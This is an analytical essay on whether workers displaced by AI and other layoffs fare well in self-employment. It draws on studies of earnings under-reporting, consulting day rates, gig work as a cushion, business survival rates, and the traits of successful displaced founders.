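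Staying close to the old field is awkward advice for people displaced by AI, because demand in that field is falling. Sarah Bana measured local job prospects by occupation and found that workers from shrinking occupations had considerably less opportunity to earn similar pay than workers from shrinking industries. An accountant laid off by a failing retailer can keep the books for a hospital, but if software reduces the need for accountants everywhere, she has to either compete in a crowded market or move to a new line of work where her accounting skills are of little use.

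Selection could explain some of Patel's gap. Patel compares losses rather than income levels, so lasting differences in ability mostly cancel out, since a less able worker would have earned less before the layoff too. But the comparison doesn't account for differences in the job offers people get afterwards. Suppose two analysts each lose a job that paid $1,500 a week. The first accepts an offer of $1,400. The second's best offer is $900, so he freelances and makes $1,000. The comparison shows the freelancer losing $500 and the other analyst losing $100, although freelancing pays him $100 more than the job he turned down.

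There are good reasons to think that displaced workers who turn to self-employment would have earned less in wage jobs too. People with highly specific skills turn to self-employment more often, and other employers would probably offer them less. Some people presumably tried self-employment only after a long job search had failed, and Fallick and colleagues found that a long spell without work goes with large losses for people who end up in wage jobs too. But selection can also work in the opposite direction. Managers, specialists and people with savings go into business more readily, and if they would have done well in any case, the true cost of self-employment is larger than the measured cost.

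Based on Patel's result, a displaced worker who starts a business should expect to report a bigger drop in income than a colleague who finds a job. The result doesn't show that she would have done better to hold out for a job, particularly if no one was offering her one.

### How much do the self-employed really earn?

The gap Patel found is part of a much older dispute about whether self-employment pays. Hamilton (2000), in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, found that most American entrepreneurs started with lower earnings than they would have had as employees, and that their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35 percent. Low-ability people moving into self-employment could not explain the gap, so Hamilton concluded that many owners must value something other than money.

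Another possibility is that they earn more than they admit. Hurst, Li and Pugsley (2010), in *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms*, tested this by looking at what people spend. Among employees, household spending rises with income in a predictable way:

log(spending) = a + b × log(true income)

If self-employed people follow the same rule but report only part of their income, they will appear to spend too much for what they earn. Let g be their extra spending, in logs, at a given reported income, and let k be the share of income they leave out. Then:

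k = 1 − exp(−g / b)

Suppose b is 0.5, so that a 10 percent rise in income goes with a rise of about 5 percent in spending. If self-employed households spend 15 percent more than employees who report the same income, then k, the share of income they leave out, is about 24 percent. Using two large US surveys, Hurst and colleagues first estimated that the self-employed leave out about 30 percent. The published version, *Are Household Surveys Like Tax Forms?* (2014), gives an average of about 25 percent. People may repeat the figure they gave the tax authority, either because it is at hand or because they don't fully trust the promise of confidentiality, even though lying to a survey brings no tax advantage. Random tax audits in the 1980s and early 1990s found that owners of unincorporated non-farm businesses had left out roughly 30 to 35 percent of their income.

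A correction of that size would remove most of Hamilton's gap. If comparable employees earn $100 and the self-employed report $65 but leave out 25 percent of their income, they actually earn about $87. The gap then falls from 35 percent to 13 percent, or to 7 percent if they leave out 30 percent. Economists disagree about whether to apply the full correction, since Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein say Hamilton's finding already allows for under-reporting. The method also assumes that the self-employed spend like employees with the same true income.

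The correction for under-reported income should probably be smaller for displaced office workers. Hurst and colleagues found much less under-reporting among people with advanced degrees. A consultant whose corporate clients record every payment has less room to under-report than a builder paid in cash. The self-employed people in the study's samples also worked 11 to 12 percent more hours a year than employees, so equal annual incomes would still mean lower hourly pay.

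Levine and Rubinstein think older research went wrong by putting very different people in one group. In *Smart and Illicit* (2013), they separated owners of incorporated businesses from owners of unincorporated ones, and estimated hourly earnings for white, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 55 between 1994 and 2010. Incorporated owners earned 48 percent more than similar employees at the mean and 28 percent more at the median. The median unincorporated owner earned less than a similar employee. Unincorporated owners outnumber incorporated ones, so pooling the two makes the typical self-employed person appear to earn little.

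The gap between 48 and 28 percent comes from a few very high earners, who raise the mean but hardly affect the median. In a hypothetical group of ten laid-off analysts, nine freelance and make $50,000 each, and the tenth builds a firm that pays her $400,000, so their mean income is $85,000. If their former colleagues in wage jobs each earn $70,000, the self-employed are $15,000 ahead at the mean and $20,000 behind at the median. The mean would matter to an investor who could back all ten, but each analyst gets only one of these incomes, so the median is a better guide for her planning. The median is also more useful for judging absorption, because the tenth analyst's income doesn't support other displaced workers unless she hires them.

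Incorporated owners had much of their earnings advantage before they started a business. People who incorporated at some point had earned about 30 percent more as employees than comparable people who never did. When Levine and Rubinstein followed the same individuals over time, they found that moving from employment to incorporated self-employment raised hourly earnings by 18 percent on average. Those who became unincorporated owners had earned less than their peers as employees. Hamilton may have seen no sign of selection on ability because the sample pooled both types of owner, and the stronger candidates who incorporated roughly offset the weaker ones who did not.

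These figures are not a good reason to advise displaced workers to incorporate. Levine and Rubinstein did not estimate what would happen if a typical person became an incorporated owner. Owners mostly choose the legal form to suit the business they have planned, and only 0.1 percent of unincorporated owners incorporate in a given year. People who have just been laid off have had little time to plan a business, so they may not do as well as owners who chose when to start.

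The evidence is split on whether displaced cognitive workers will resemble incorporated or unincorporated owners. Levine and Rubinstein (2017) found that incorporated owners do work that demands non-routine cognitive skills, while unincorporated owners rely more on manual skills. They also found that people gained from becoming entrepreneurs at every decile of the earnings distribution. These findings are encouraging for a redundant engineer or management consultant. But *When automation hits jobs*, which ranks occupations by how easily machines could take them over, found that workers in the most automatable ones tended to move into unemployment or unincorporated self-employment, and less often into incorporated businesses. This is a simple correlation, and the index dates from before generative AI, but it suggests that automation sends more people into unincorporated self-employment, which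 pays badly.

Autonomy may make up for some of the lost income. Fed Communities (2024), a site run by the US Federal Reserve banks, lists flexibility and being one's own boss among the reasons people become self-employed, and notes that women are more likely than men to give reasons other than money. The size of a pay cut indicates how much someone values independence only if she chose to take it. When someone leaves a $90,000 job to make $70,000 on her own, it is reasonable to infer that independence is worth at least $20,000 a year to her. But someone whose employer abolished the $90,000 job did not choose to give up the money, and she may dislike looking for clients. Some necessity entrepreneurs do still come to value the freedom.

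### The day rate that matches a $90,000 salary

Wage comparisons also make self-employment look better than it is, because they leave out what employers pay on top of wages. If an American analyst who earned $90,000 becomes an unincorporated consultant, her daily rate must be high enough to replace both her salary and those additional payments for her to live as well as before.

| Item | Amount per year | Basis |
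|---|---|---|
| Old salary after the employee's payroll tax | $83,115 | Assumption: 7.65% payroll tax |
| Health insurance the employer used to pay for | $9,000 | Assumption: cover for one person, no subsidy |
| Pension contribution the employer used to make | $3,600 | Assumption: 4% of salary |
| Self-employment tax | $15,749 | Assumption: 15.3% of 92.35% of profit |
| **Profit needed** | **$111,464** | Sum of the rows above |
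| Software, equipment, accountant, liability insurance | $6,000 | Assumption |
| **Revenue needed** | **$117,464** | Profit plus expenses |

The self-employment tax is high because she now pays both the employee's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare. The example also holds her income tax constant. This is roughly right, because deducting her insurance premiums, her pension contributions and half of the self-employment tax brings her taxable income back to about $91,000. The example leaves out a separate federal deduction for business income, which would lower the required rate a little.

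She must then earn the $117,464 on the days that clients pay for. If 10 public holidays, 15 days of leave and 5 sick days come out of 260 weekdays a year, she has 230 working days. If she bills 150 of those and spends the other 80 finding work, sending invoices and waiting between projects, she has to charge $783 a day. Her old salary divided by 260 weekdays is $346 a day.

The number of billed days affects the rate she needs more than any other assumption. She needs to charge $587 a day if she bills 200 days, and $1,175 if she bills 100. A newly displaced consultant with few clients is more likely to be near 100. Health insurance is the next most important assumption. If she has a family to cover and the premium is $20,000, the rate she needs at 150 days rises to about $870. The premium may also increase. The *December Jobs Report* from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group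 for workers, describes insurance costs rising sharply after Congress let health tax credits expire.

At $783 a day, she only breaks even, but her profit is 1.24 times her old salary, so a survey that compared the two would show a 24 percent gain. At $500 a day, her profit is $69,000, or 77 percent of her old salary, but after tax, insurance and pension she has 56 percent of what she used to have. Comparing profit with salary therefore overstates her earnings, which is the opposite of the bias that Hurst and colleagues found. For a professional who declares all her income, the overstatement could easily be the larger of the two biases.

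Her old salary may also be the wrong target. Many displaced workers accept pay cuts of about a fifth. If the best job she could now get pays a fifth less, or $72,000, she needs to charge only about $650 a day to do as well on her own, with the other assumptions unchanged. If she charges between $650 and $783, she is worse off than before the layoff but better off than she would be in that job. If clients start paying less because AI can do part of the work, her income will fall by a larger percentage than her rate, because her premiums, pension saving and expenses stay the same. A 20 percent cut from $783 would reduce the income she lives on by 24 percent.

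### Platform work as a cushion

Someone who can't find clients at $650 a day can still start driving for Uber within days or weeks. In the mid-2010s, finance researcher Jordan Nickerson noticed that some of his drivers were engineers and other workers between jobs, according to UW Foster School of Business' *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*. He and his co-authors then studied how access to gig work changes people's finances after a layoff.

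*Gig-Labor* matches unemployment insurance records with individual credit files. Uber reached different cities at different times and accepted only cars below a certain age, so the paper compares laid-off workers before and after Uber's arrival, and those whose cars qualified with those whose cars did not. With access to Uber, laid-off workers borrowed less, missed fewer debt payments and were less likely to apply for unemployment benefits. These effects were much weaker among people who leased their cars, for whom driving was less practical, which supports the view that Uber caused the effects. The drop in benefit claims means that some drivers were earning fares in place of benefits they might have received without working, so the net gain was smaller than the fares.

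The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Bridging the Gap* uses bank records to show that a family's cash balance and take-home pay were each down almost 10 percent about two weeks before its first platform income. Income from government sources fell by more than 20 percent over the last ten weeks before the family joined, perhaps because benefits were running out. All three recovered in the 20 weeks after it joined. Many drivers stop soon after starting because they have found another job, so high turnover doesn't necessarily mean that the work disappointed them. The Institute also cautions that platform income is not profit. Drivers have to cover fuel, repairs and wear on the car, and even they may not know how much is left.

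Most people who work through online platforms do so to supplement other income. *Current Research on the Gig Economy* (2021) quotes the abstract of a study of US tax records that the economist Dmitri Koustas worked on. According to the abstract, the share of the workforce with income from non-employee work rose by 1.9 percentage points between 2000 and 2016. More than half of that rise came after 2013, almost all of it through online platforms, and the new earnings were mainly supplemental. Such income can help after a layoff, but few people were replacing a professional salary with it.

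Platform work can soften the initial fall in income, but it could still do harm in the long run if some people stay in it and search less hard for a wage job. An analyst who drives for two years pays her bills, but she does not keep up her skills or contacts, and employers may treat that time as a gap.

All of this evidence comes from a time when most displaced workers could expect to find another job. Koustas told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that gig work can help people through a hard period while the economy is healthy, but probably not through a recession, when more people want to drive and fewer want rides. Large-scale displacement of office workers could have a similar effect even without a recession, because the people losing their jobs would include many of the commuters and business travellers who pay for rides.

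## How long do their businesses last, and what comes after?

About half of new American businesses with employees survive for five years, and about a third survive for ten. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) puts one-year survival at 77.9 percent in 2025, down from 79.4 percent in 2019. Of the firms founded in March 2019, 51.6 percent were still operating five years later, according to Sherwood News (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7 percent of the establishments opened in March 2013 survived to March 2023.

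These rates are close to the long-run averages. For 1994 to 2022, the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) reports survival rates of 49.2 percent at five years and 33.9 percent at ten. Recessions lower survival somewhat, and the one-year rate fell to 75.2 percent in 2009. Businesses are most likely to close in their early years, and 69.5 percent of those that reach five years survive to ten.

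These figures cover only businesses with employees, so they exclude a laid-off accountant who sets up alone. About 82 percent of small US businesses have no employees. *The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2022) uses tax records to follow every business started between 1995 and 2011, about 4.1 million a year. Eighty-nine percent began without employees, and these survived at a far lower rate than businesses with employees.

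| Businesses | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With employees, opened March 2013 | 79.6% | 68.9% | 50.6% | 34.7% |
| – in professional, scientific and technical services | 77.0% | 66.0% | 46.3% | 30.9% |
| – in information | 74.9% | 63.5% | 44.3% | 29.1% |
| All start-ups, 1995–2011 | 59% | 47% | 33% | – |

By the seventh year, 29 percent of all start-ups were still operating. If those that began with employees survived at the official rates, about 57 percent of those that began without employees lasted one year and 31 percent lasted five. The official survival rates are higher partly because they leave out businesses that close before they hire anyone. They also treat a business as new when it first hires. A consultant who works alone for three years and then hires an assistant is counted as a start-up at that point, after her riskiest years have passed. About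 a fifth of firms hiring their first employee had previously operated without employees.

The tax records have the opposite problem, because they include hobbies and odd jobs that nobody meant to live on. An analyst who invoices a former colleague once while looking for work counts as a start-up and, a year later, as a closure. When Fairlie and colleagues dropped sole proprietors who had no separate business tax number, five-year survival rose to 45 percent. The rate for displaced workers who seriously try to make a living is probably between 33 and 45 percent, if their businesses survive about as well as other people's.

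### Closing is different from failing

None of these series records why a business closed. The owner may have run out of money, but she may also have retired, finished the one big project she started the business for, or accepted a good job. To find out what happened to her, researchers have to follow her as well as the business.

Among US businesses without employees, 36.4 percent of the sole proprietorships operating in 2018 had closed or gone inactive by 2019, according to Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues (2025) in *Business owners and the self-employed*. The rate was 26.1 percent among those with a separate business tax number and 12.5 percent among partnerships. But of the 14.7 million people who lived on self-employment alone in 2018, 80 percent still had some self-employment income the following year.

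People outlast their businesses for several reasons. An owner who switches from market research to teaching is counted as one business closing and another opening. Many owners have more than one business, so they can close one and stay self-employed. Over half of the ownership positions in the data belong to people who also earn a wage, many of whom can easily drop the sideline.

People who stop being self-employed can still end up badly off. Of those living on self-employment alone in 2018, 16.5 percent had no recorded earnings in 2019, while 10 percent had a wage job, in place of the business or alongside it. Some of the 16.5 percent had retired, since workers aged 55 and over are about twice as likely as those aged 35 to 54 to rely only on self-employment. The figures also include people who had been in business for decades, so they are a poor guide to how someone who started last year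 will fare.

### Who goes back to a job?

Luque and Jones (2016) studied only newcomers to self-employment in their Census Bureau working paper, *Differences in Self-employment Duration by Year of Entry & Pre-entry Wage-sector Attachment*. They linked survey answers to tax returns for about 32,000 people who became self-employed between 2005 and 2009. All of them said self-employment was their main work, and none had filed self-employment taxes in the previous two years. Luque and Jones counted people as having left self-employment if they stopped filing those taxes for two years in a row, then checked whether an employer had reported paying them a wage the next year.

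Of the people who became self-employed in 2005, 54.2 percent were self-employed for at least five calendar years, counting the first. Of those who started in 2009, 43.9 percent were. These rates are higher than the survival rates for all start-ups, partly because they are based on people rather than businesses and exclude most side work. The study also left out anyone who stopped being self-employed for two years or more and later returned to it.

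Luque and Jones grouped the newcomers by how many weeks they had worked in the year before, as a measure of their attachment to wage work. The exit rates below are adjusted for age, education, industry and local unemployment, among other things. The last column is the product of the yearly chances of staying.

| Weeks worked in the year before | Left within a year, 2005 starters | Left within a year, 2009 starters | Still self-employed in fifth calendar year, 2005 starters |
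|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 26.9% | 30.1% | 44% |
| 14 to 26 | 21.4% | 20.7% | 51% |
| 27 to 39 | 19.5% | 26.5% | 52% |
| 40 or more | 18.2% | 23.0% | 58% |

The groups also differed in what people did after leaving self-employment. Among people who had worked 40 weeks or more, 13 to 17 percent moved to a wage job after the first year, depending on when they started, and 5 to 6 percent stopped working, so nearly three in four of those who left took a wage job. Among people who had worked 13 weeks or fewer, at most about four in ten of those who left after the first year took a wage job, and more became unemployed or left the labour force.

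A displaced worker could fall into either group. Someone who loses a job in December and starts freelancing in January has a full year of work behind her, while someone who first spends ten months applying for jobs does not. Those who start quickly may already have had clients waiting, and those who search for a long time may have the weakest prospects in any kind of work. The low-attachment group also includes many people who were never laid off, and 23 percent of it was aged 65 or over. Luque and Jones can therefore show that a long gap before starting is associated with worse outcomes, but not that starting sooner would improve them.

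### Self-employment as an experiment

If most people with a solid work history can go back to a job, a bad year in business costs them less than it seems. Comparisons of yearly income miss this. Hamilton's, for example, leaves out what people earn after they quit their business.

Gustavo Manso, a finance professor at Berkeley, made this criticism in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2014, final version 2016). People rarely know how well a business will do until they try it. Those who do badly can stop after a year or two, and those who do well can continue for decades. Data from a single year therefore give the wrong average return from starting a business and make it look riskier than it is.

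Take the analyst who lost a $90,000 job, and suppose that she has an offer of $72,000. She could consult instead, with a 30 percent chance of making $100,000 a year and a 70 percent chance of making $40,000, and one year would be enough to tell her which. Over ten years, her expected earnings from trying are:

expected earnings = Y + 9 × [p × H + (1 − p) × max(L, w)]

Y is her expected income in the first year ($58,000), p is the chance of success, H and L are the good and bad incomes, and w is the wage she could get if she went back. The term max(L, w) means that she takes whichever of the two is larger. Leaving out taxes, insurance and interest, her choices look like this:

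| What she does | Expected earnings over ten years |
|---|---|
| Takes the $72,000 job and keeps it | $720,000 |
| Consults, with no way back to a job | $580,000 |
| Consults, and can go back at $72,000 | $781,600 |
| Consults, and can go back at $50,000 | $643,000 |

In the first year she expects to make $14,000 less than the job would pay, so her choice would look bad in a survey taken then. Over ten years she comes out $61,600 ahead, as long as she can go back to a job at $72,000. Being able to go back also limits her losses. If the business does poorly, she earns $688,000 over the decade, compared with $400,000 if she had to stay in it.

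Manso analyzed a survey that followed more than 5,000 Americans from 1979 to 2012. According to InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?*, people who had tried self-employment earned more over their lives on average than those who had stayed in salaried jobs, and their lifetime earnings varied only slightly more. Just over half of the spells of self-employment lasted two years or less, according to the business blog CEO Blog Nation.

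Other economists reached similar conclusions with formal models of people's careers. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, found that people often move between paid work and self-employment, which is consistent with learning by trial. Their model accounts for the fact that people who try self-employment are not a random group. In it, the option of returning to paid work raises the lifetime value of self-employment above what a single year's pay suggests. Sylvain Catherine, then at HEC Paris, estimated that this option is worth €82,000 to a new entrepreneur and by itself accounts for 19 percent of firm creation. Such estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how quickly people learn and how easily they find jobs.

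### What do they earn when they go back?

In Manso's data, much of the financial gain came as higher wages after the business had closed. The John Locke Foundation's *Another benefit of the entrepreneurial spirit* (2016) quotes him as saying that there is "a reasonable payoff." Running a business may teach people to sell, manage money or deal with clients, and introduce them to future employers. The higher wages could also partly reflect selection, if people who would get good offers anyway are more likely to try self-employment.

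Employers might also hold self-employment against an applicant, for instance because her work is hard to verify or because they expect her to leave again. Manso's results make a large average wage penalty unlikely among people who get hired, but they are much weaker evidence on whether former freelancers get fewer offers, because applicants whom every employer rejects have no wages to compare. A better test would be to send employers pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant spent the last two years freelancing.

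Displaced workers may benefit less than the average in Manso's survey, because many people in it presumably chose when to become self-employed. If someone consults for two years after a layoff, an employer may suspect they were mostly unemployed, particularly if they had few clients.

### If there is no job to go back to

The argument for experimenting with self-employment holds only if people whose businesses fail can return to fairly good wage jobs. In the analyst's case, consulting beats the $72,000 job only if she could later return to a job paying at least about $62,200, a pay cut of about 14 percent. Displaced workers often take bigger cuts than that, even when other employers still want their skills.

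Past recessions suggest that some self-employed people can return to wage jobs even when the job market is weak. Unemployment peaked in October 2009, yet even among people who became self-employed that year, those with a full year of work behind them moved to wage jobs at about the same rate as earlier starters. This is encouraging, but employers hire again after a recession, whereas jobs AI takes over may never return.

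The effect on the analyst's choice depends on how employers use the technology. Suppose they keep their existing analysts but stop hiring new ones, as much of the recent evidence on white-collar work suggests. Anyone who left to try a business then can't get hired again. The analyst should therefore take the $72,000 offer, since the job is worth $720,000 over ten years and consulting only $580,000. If she has no offer, consulting may still be better than unemployment, but she can no longer treat it as a low-risk experiment.

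If the technology instead lowers pay for everyone in the occupation, consulting can look better by comparison. Suppose the $72,000 job pays only $50,000 from the second year on, and she would also earn $50,000 if she gave up consulting and went back to a job. Over ten years, she would make $522,000 by staying in the job and $643,000 by trying to consult. The consulting figure is $138,600 lower than if she could go back at $72,000, but still higher than the figure for staying. This assumes a successful consultant keeps making $100,000. If clients can use the same software and her income in the good case falls to $60,000 after the first year, consulting brings in $535,000, only $13,000 more than staying.

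Someone who doubts she could return to wage work later can try the business alongside a wage job. Goetz and colleagues found that only 2.2 percent of people with both wage and self-employment income in 2018 had no earnings in 2019, compared with 16.5 percent of those with self-employment income alone. The two groups differ in age and much else, so the gap overstates the wage job's effect. A displaced worker would also have to find such a job, though it could be part-time or in another field. She would have fewer hours for clients and might take longer to learn whether the business could support her, but she would still have a wage if it could not.

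## Which displaced workers succeed?

Some economists have found that necessity entrepreneurs, such as laid-off workers who start a business, do worse than voluntary ones, and others have found that they do better. The two groups of economists studied very different people, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Laid-off workers might do worse because they often can't save, plan and line up customers before they leave their jobs, as voluntary entrepreneurs can.

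### Evidence on both sides

*Unemployment, Entrepreneurship and Firm Outcomes* (Galindo da Fonseca, 2022) found that unemployed people were more likely to start firms, but that these necessity entrepreneurs' firms were smaller and failed more often than those of otherwise identical founders who had jobs. Galindo da Fonseca used Canadian records that link owners, employers and employees, and relied on firm closures to isolate the effect of unemployment.

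His explanation is that unemployed people have less to give up, so they pursue ideas that they would pass up if they had a job. Suppose a woman's business idea is equally likely to be worth any amount between $0 and $100,000 a year. If she has a $72,000 job, she acts only on ideas worth more than that, which are worth $86,000 on average. If she has lost the job and lives on $20,000 in benefits, she acts on anything above $20,000, and the average falls to $60,000, even though she is just as capable. She is also more likely to close a business she started after a layoff, since a job offer of $65,000 would beat more than half of the ideas she is now willing to try. But an idea worth $40,000 still leaves her better off than benefits would, even though it lowers the average for unemployed founders.

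Babina (2020), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, found that some people who left struggling employers started strong firms. She used Census records from 25 states and the District of Columbia to follow the staff of US public companies from 1990 to 2003. When a whole industry slumped, she compared companies that had entered the slump with high debt to those that had entered with low debt. On average, 1.5 percent of employees joined the founding team of a new firm within three years. In a slump, one standard deviation more debt raised that share by about a fifth, to 1.8 percent.

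Start-ups whose founders came from more indebted companies grew faster. Among those that survived five years, start-ups had roughly 4 percent more staff for each standard deviation of additional debt at the founder's old employer. Babina also says they survived better, but that evidence is weaker because the difference in closures across all founders could be due to chance. The faster growth came entirely from founders who had earned more than the median at their old company. For lower earners, the employer's distress made no detectable difference to the new firm's growth.

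Many of these people were not displaced workers. Babina could not tell layoffs from resignations, and she counted the five best-paid people at a new firm as its founding team, so some were early hires. She also left out anyone who worked alone. Start-ups in her data had an average of 11 workers in their first year, and 63 percent of the start-ups were incorporated.

The founders seem to have done well partly because they took something valuable with them. The effect was concentrated in services and high-tech industries, where much of a company's value lies in its staff's knowledge and contacts, and in states that rarely enforce non-compete agreements, which stop former employees from setting up as rivals. Babina concludes that employees left with projects and clients that their employers could no longer afford to pursue. She estimates that the old companies lost 11.3 jobs per 100 because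 of distress and that the start-ups created 3.8, about a third of the loss.

Cognitive automation may leave displaced workers with far fewer clients to take over. A company that replaces its analysts with software isn't necessarily short of money, and it will usually want to keep the clients those analysts served. An analyst could still win clients who prefer to deal with a person, but she would be competing with her old employer for them.

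Hacamo and Kleiner's *Forced Entrepreneurs* (2022) studies students from elite American colleges who graduated into a recession. According to *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025), they started sophisticated businesses that performed well. These graduates had no job to lose, so they are closer to the young people whom employers have stopped hiring than to displaced workers. An elite degree also brings contacts and credibility that most job seekers lack.

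### Displaced founders in Canada

D'Astous and colleagues tested whether displaced workers' success depends on the kind of business they run. They used Canadian tax records from 2001 to 2021, which cover every taxpayer and include incorporated and unincorporated businesses. They selected workers with at least three years of service who lost their jobs between 2007 and 2015 in layoffs that cut at least 30 percent of an employer's staff in a year.

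Canadian employers must report whether each departing worker quit or was laid off, which makes these data unusually good. D'Astous and colleagues cite a study by Birinci and co-authors, which found that only about a quarter of the people counted as mass-layoff victims by the usual method, which lacks this information, had been laid off. More than 45 percent of the errors came from name changes, mergers and similar events, and the rest were people who had quit. Mass-layoff studies that lack such records and don't otherwise correct for these events may include many workers who were never displaced.

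The layoffs made people more likely to own a business. The share who owned an unincorporated business rose to 2.5 percentage points above that of similar workers who had kept their jobs, and the gap in incorporated ownership was still widening six years later. D'Astous and colleagues then paired each displaced founder with a voluntary founder who had started a business of the same legal form in the same industry and year. They also matched the pairs on age, earlier pay, length of service, and the age and size of their former employers.

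| Displaced founders compared with matched voluntary founders, yearly average over years 1 to 5 | Unincorporated | Incorporated |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −$22,193 | −$63,625 |
| Gross profit | +$2,318 | −$29,979 |
| Payroll | −$992 | −$20,799 |
| Employees | −0.09 | −1.08 |

Displaced founders earned slightly more than their matches in unincorporated businesses and much less in incorporated ones. D'Astous and colleagues explain this with a theory by Levine and Rubinstein, in which an incorporated business requires skill, capital and ready cash, while an unincorporated one requires little of each and appeals mainly to people who want to be their own boss. A displaced worker may lack what an incorporated business requires. In an unincorporated business, she may earn more than someone who chose it for independence, because she needs the money and runs the business for profit.

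The figures fit the first half of this explanation well. Displaced founders' companies had $136,552 less in assets from the first year, when their sales and profits were not measurably lower. The gaps in sales and profits opened up later, as one would expect if a shortage of capital was holding the companies back. The same pattern would also appear if displaced founders had planned smaller companies.

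The evidence for the second half is weaker. The paper defines gross profit as revenue minus expenses, and it reports that unincorporated displaced founders made $2,318 more profit than their matches. But they had $22,193 less revenue and only $9,877 less in expenses, which implies $12,316 less profit. D'Astous and colleagues cap the extreme values of each variable separately, so their averages need not add up, and a few large businesses might explain the discrepancy. If so, the typical displaced founder could have made slightly more profit than the typical voluntary one, even though displaced founders as a group made less.

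Even if the estimate is right, an extra $2,318 a year is small compared with what these workers had lost. Mass layoffs cut displaced workers' wage earnings by about $15,000 on average, and earnings had not fully recovered six years later. Earning more than a matched voluntary founder is also a weak test of success if many voluntary founders accept a low income in order to be independent.

Based on these results, d'Astous and colleagues suggest that it may suit displaced workers to "aim low" and choose the simpler legal form. The comparison doesn't support going that far, because the kind of business someone plans usually determines its legal form. The safer advice is to be wary of ventures that need a lot of capital, whatever their legal form.

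### Colleagues who had run a business

Some displaced founders did well with incorporated businesses too. D'Astous and colleagues sorted workers by the share of their former coworkers who owned a business. Adding up their estimates gives the following gaps for incorporated firms.

| Share of former colleagues who owned a business | Yearly gross profit compared with voluntary founders |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | +$11,700 |
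| Second quarter | −$6,100 |
| Third quarter | −$29,800 |
| Lowest quarter | −$94,100 |

The difference between the top and bottom quarters is about $106,000 a year, far more than the average gap between displaced and voluntary founders. Colleagues who have run a company can explain how to register one, find funding and hire people, and may pass on customers. Having such colleagues made no clear difference to unincorporated businesses, where there is less to learn.

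People do not end up with business-owning colleagues at random. A consultancy full of former founders may attract staff who already hope to start a business. The estimates also compare each group of displaced workers with voluntary founders in general, rather than with those who had similar colleagues, so they can't show whether such colleagues are especially useful after a layoff or equally useful to anyone who starts a company.

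Workers' rank at their old employer, measured by their pay relative to coworkers, did not predict success in either kind of business. D'Astous and colleagues take this to mean that the skills that get people promoted don't carry over to running a business. For incorporated firms, their data are too imprecise to settle the question. The best-paid quarter made an estimated $28,600 a year less than the worst-paid quarter, relative to voluntary founders, but the margin of error runs from about $146,000 less to $89,000 more, so rank could still have a large effect.

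### Who was in each study?

| Study | Who was pushed out | Kind of business | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galindo da Fonseca | Canadians whose employer closed | New firms | Smaller, failed more often |
| Babina | Staff of indebted US public companies, including people who quit | New firms with employees | Faster growth if the founder had been well paid |
| Hacamo and Kleiner | Elite US graduates in a recession | Sophisticated businesses | Performed well |
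| d'Astous and colleagues | Canadians cut in mass layoffs | Incorporated | Smaller, less profitable |
| d'Astous and colleagues | Canadians cut in mass layoffs | Unincorporated | Smaller, slightly more profitable |
| Dal-Ri | Brazilians cut in mass layoffs | Registered businesses, mostly without employees | Survived as long as those of people who quit |

The studies that found good results for ambitious businesses looked at well-paid employees and elite graduates. Ordinary laid-off workers who started similar businesses did worse than voluntary founders, unless many of their colleagues had run businesses. D'Astous and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether a founder's resources match what the business needs, and the other studies are consistent with that.

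The findings also conflict partly because success can be measured in different ways. Both Canadian studies found that displaced workers start smaller firms. That is underperformance if founders are judged by the jobs they create, but a laid-off bookkeeper who works alone and covers her rent has still managed to support herself.

The Brazilian layoffs of 2012 to 2014 offer the most direct comparison of business survival between people who lost a job and people who quit. Dal-Ri found that 60.3 percent of businesses started after a layoff lasted at least five years, compared with 60.1 percent of those started by people who had quit. The similar rates suggest that starting a business because of a layoff does not by itself make it more likely to fail, at least in a country where most of these businesses have no employees. Both rates are well above American rates for all start-ups, perhaps because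 registering and keeping a small business in Brazil had become so cheap.

### What successful founders have in common

Among the laid-off Brazilians, Dal-Ri found that former managers' businesses were 5.3 percentage points more likely to last five years than those of other workers with similar pay. A degree made little difference. Among people who had quit their jobs, general education was linked to business survival, but management experience was not.

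The likely reason is that laid-off managers more often started businesses in industries they had worked in before. Only 19 percent of laid-off founders did so, but managers were 5.6 percentage points more likely to. Among former managers, those in a familiar industry were 8.7 percentage points more likely to stay in business for five years. Managers who quit were less likely than other quitters to stay in a familiar industry, perhaps because they had left to try something new. Laid-off managers also chose fast-growing industries slightly more often, but that had no clear link with survival.

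Rauch and Koyama (2025) found a similar advantage in a broader group of Brazilians, who had left formal jobs between 2002 and 2014 to start a limited company or take another job. Former managers were 5 percent of the group but 19 percent of the founders, and their firms made 27 percent of the hires at start-up. The average founder who had been a manager therefore hired about 40 percent more people than the average founder overall. Many of these people left their jobs by choice, so the figures don't show who copes best with a layoff.

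The Canadian measure of rank differs from management experience, because a senior engineer or a star salesperson may be among the best-paid people in a firm without managing anyone. Dal-Ri also measured survival rather than profit. The Brazilian finding is the better guide to whether managers do well after a layoff, because it is much more precise and is based on managers identified by occupation.

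Whether skills transfer to other employers affects who starts a business, but its effect on success is less clear. Akinsanmi Oyedeji's *The workers you let go today may be the founders you compete with tomorrow* describes her research using a Korean survey that follows the same workers over many years. Workers who thought their knowledge was of little use elsewhere were more than five times as likely to start a business after losing a job as after leaving one voluntarily. The effect was stronger among those who had expected to stay with their employer.

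Some of these people may have misjudged their prospects. Akinsanmi Oyedeji notes that workers routinely overestimate how specific their skills are to one firm, because they think of those skills in terms of the firm's systems and routines. An insurance administrator may believe that she knows only her company's claims software, when she also knows how to settle a disputed claim. She might then start a business even though another insurer would have hired her. If she is right about her skills, clients may have as little use for them as employers do. In either case, a strong push into self-employment is not a sign that someone will succeed at it.

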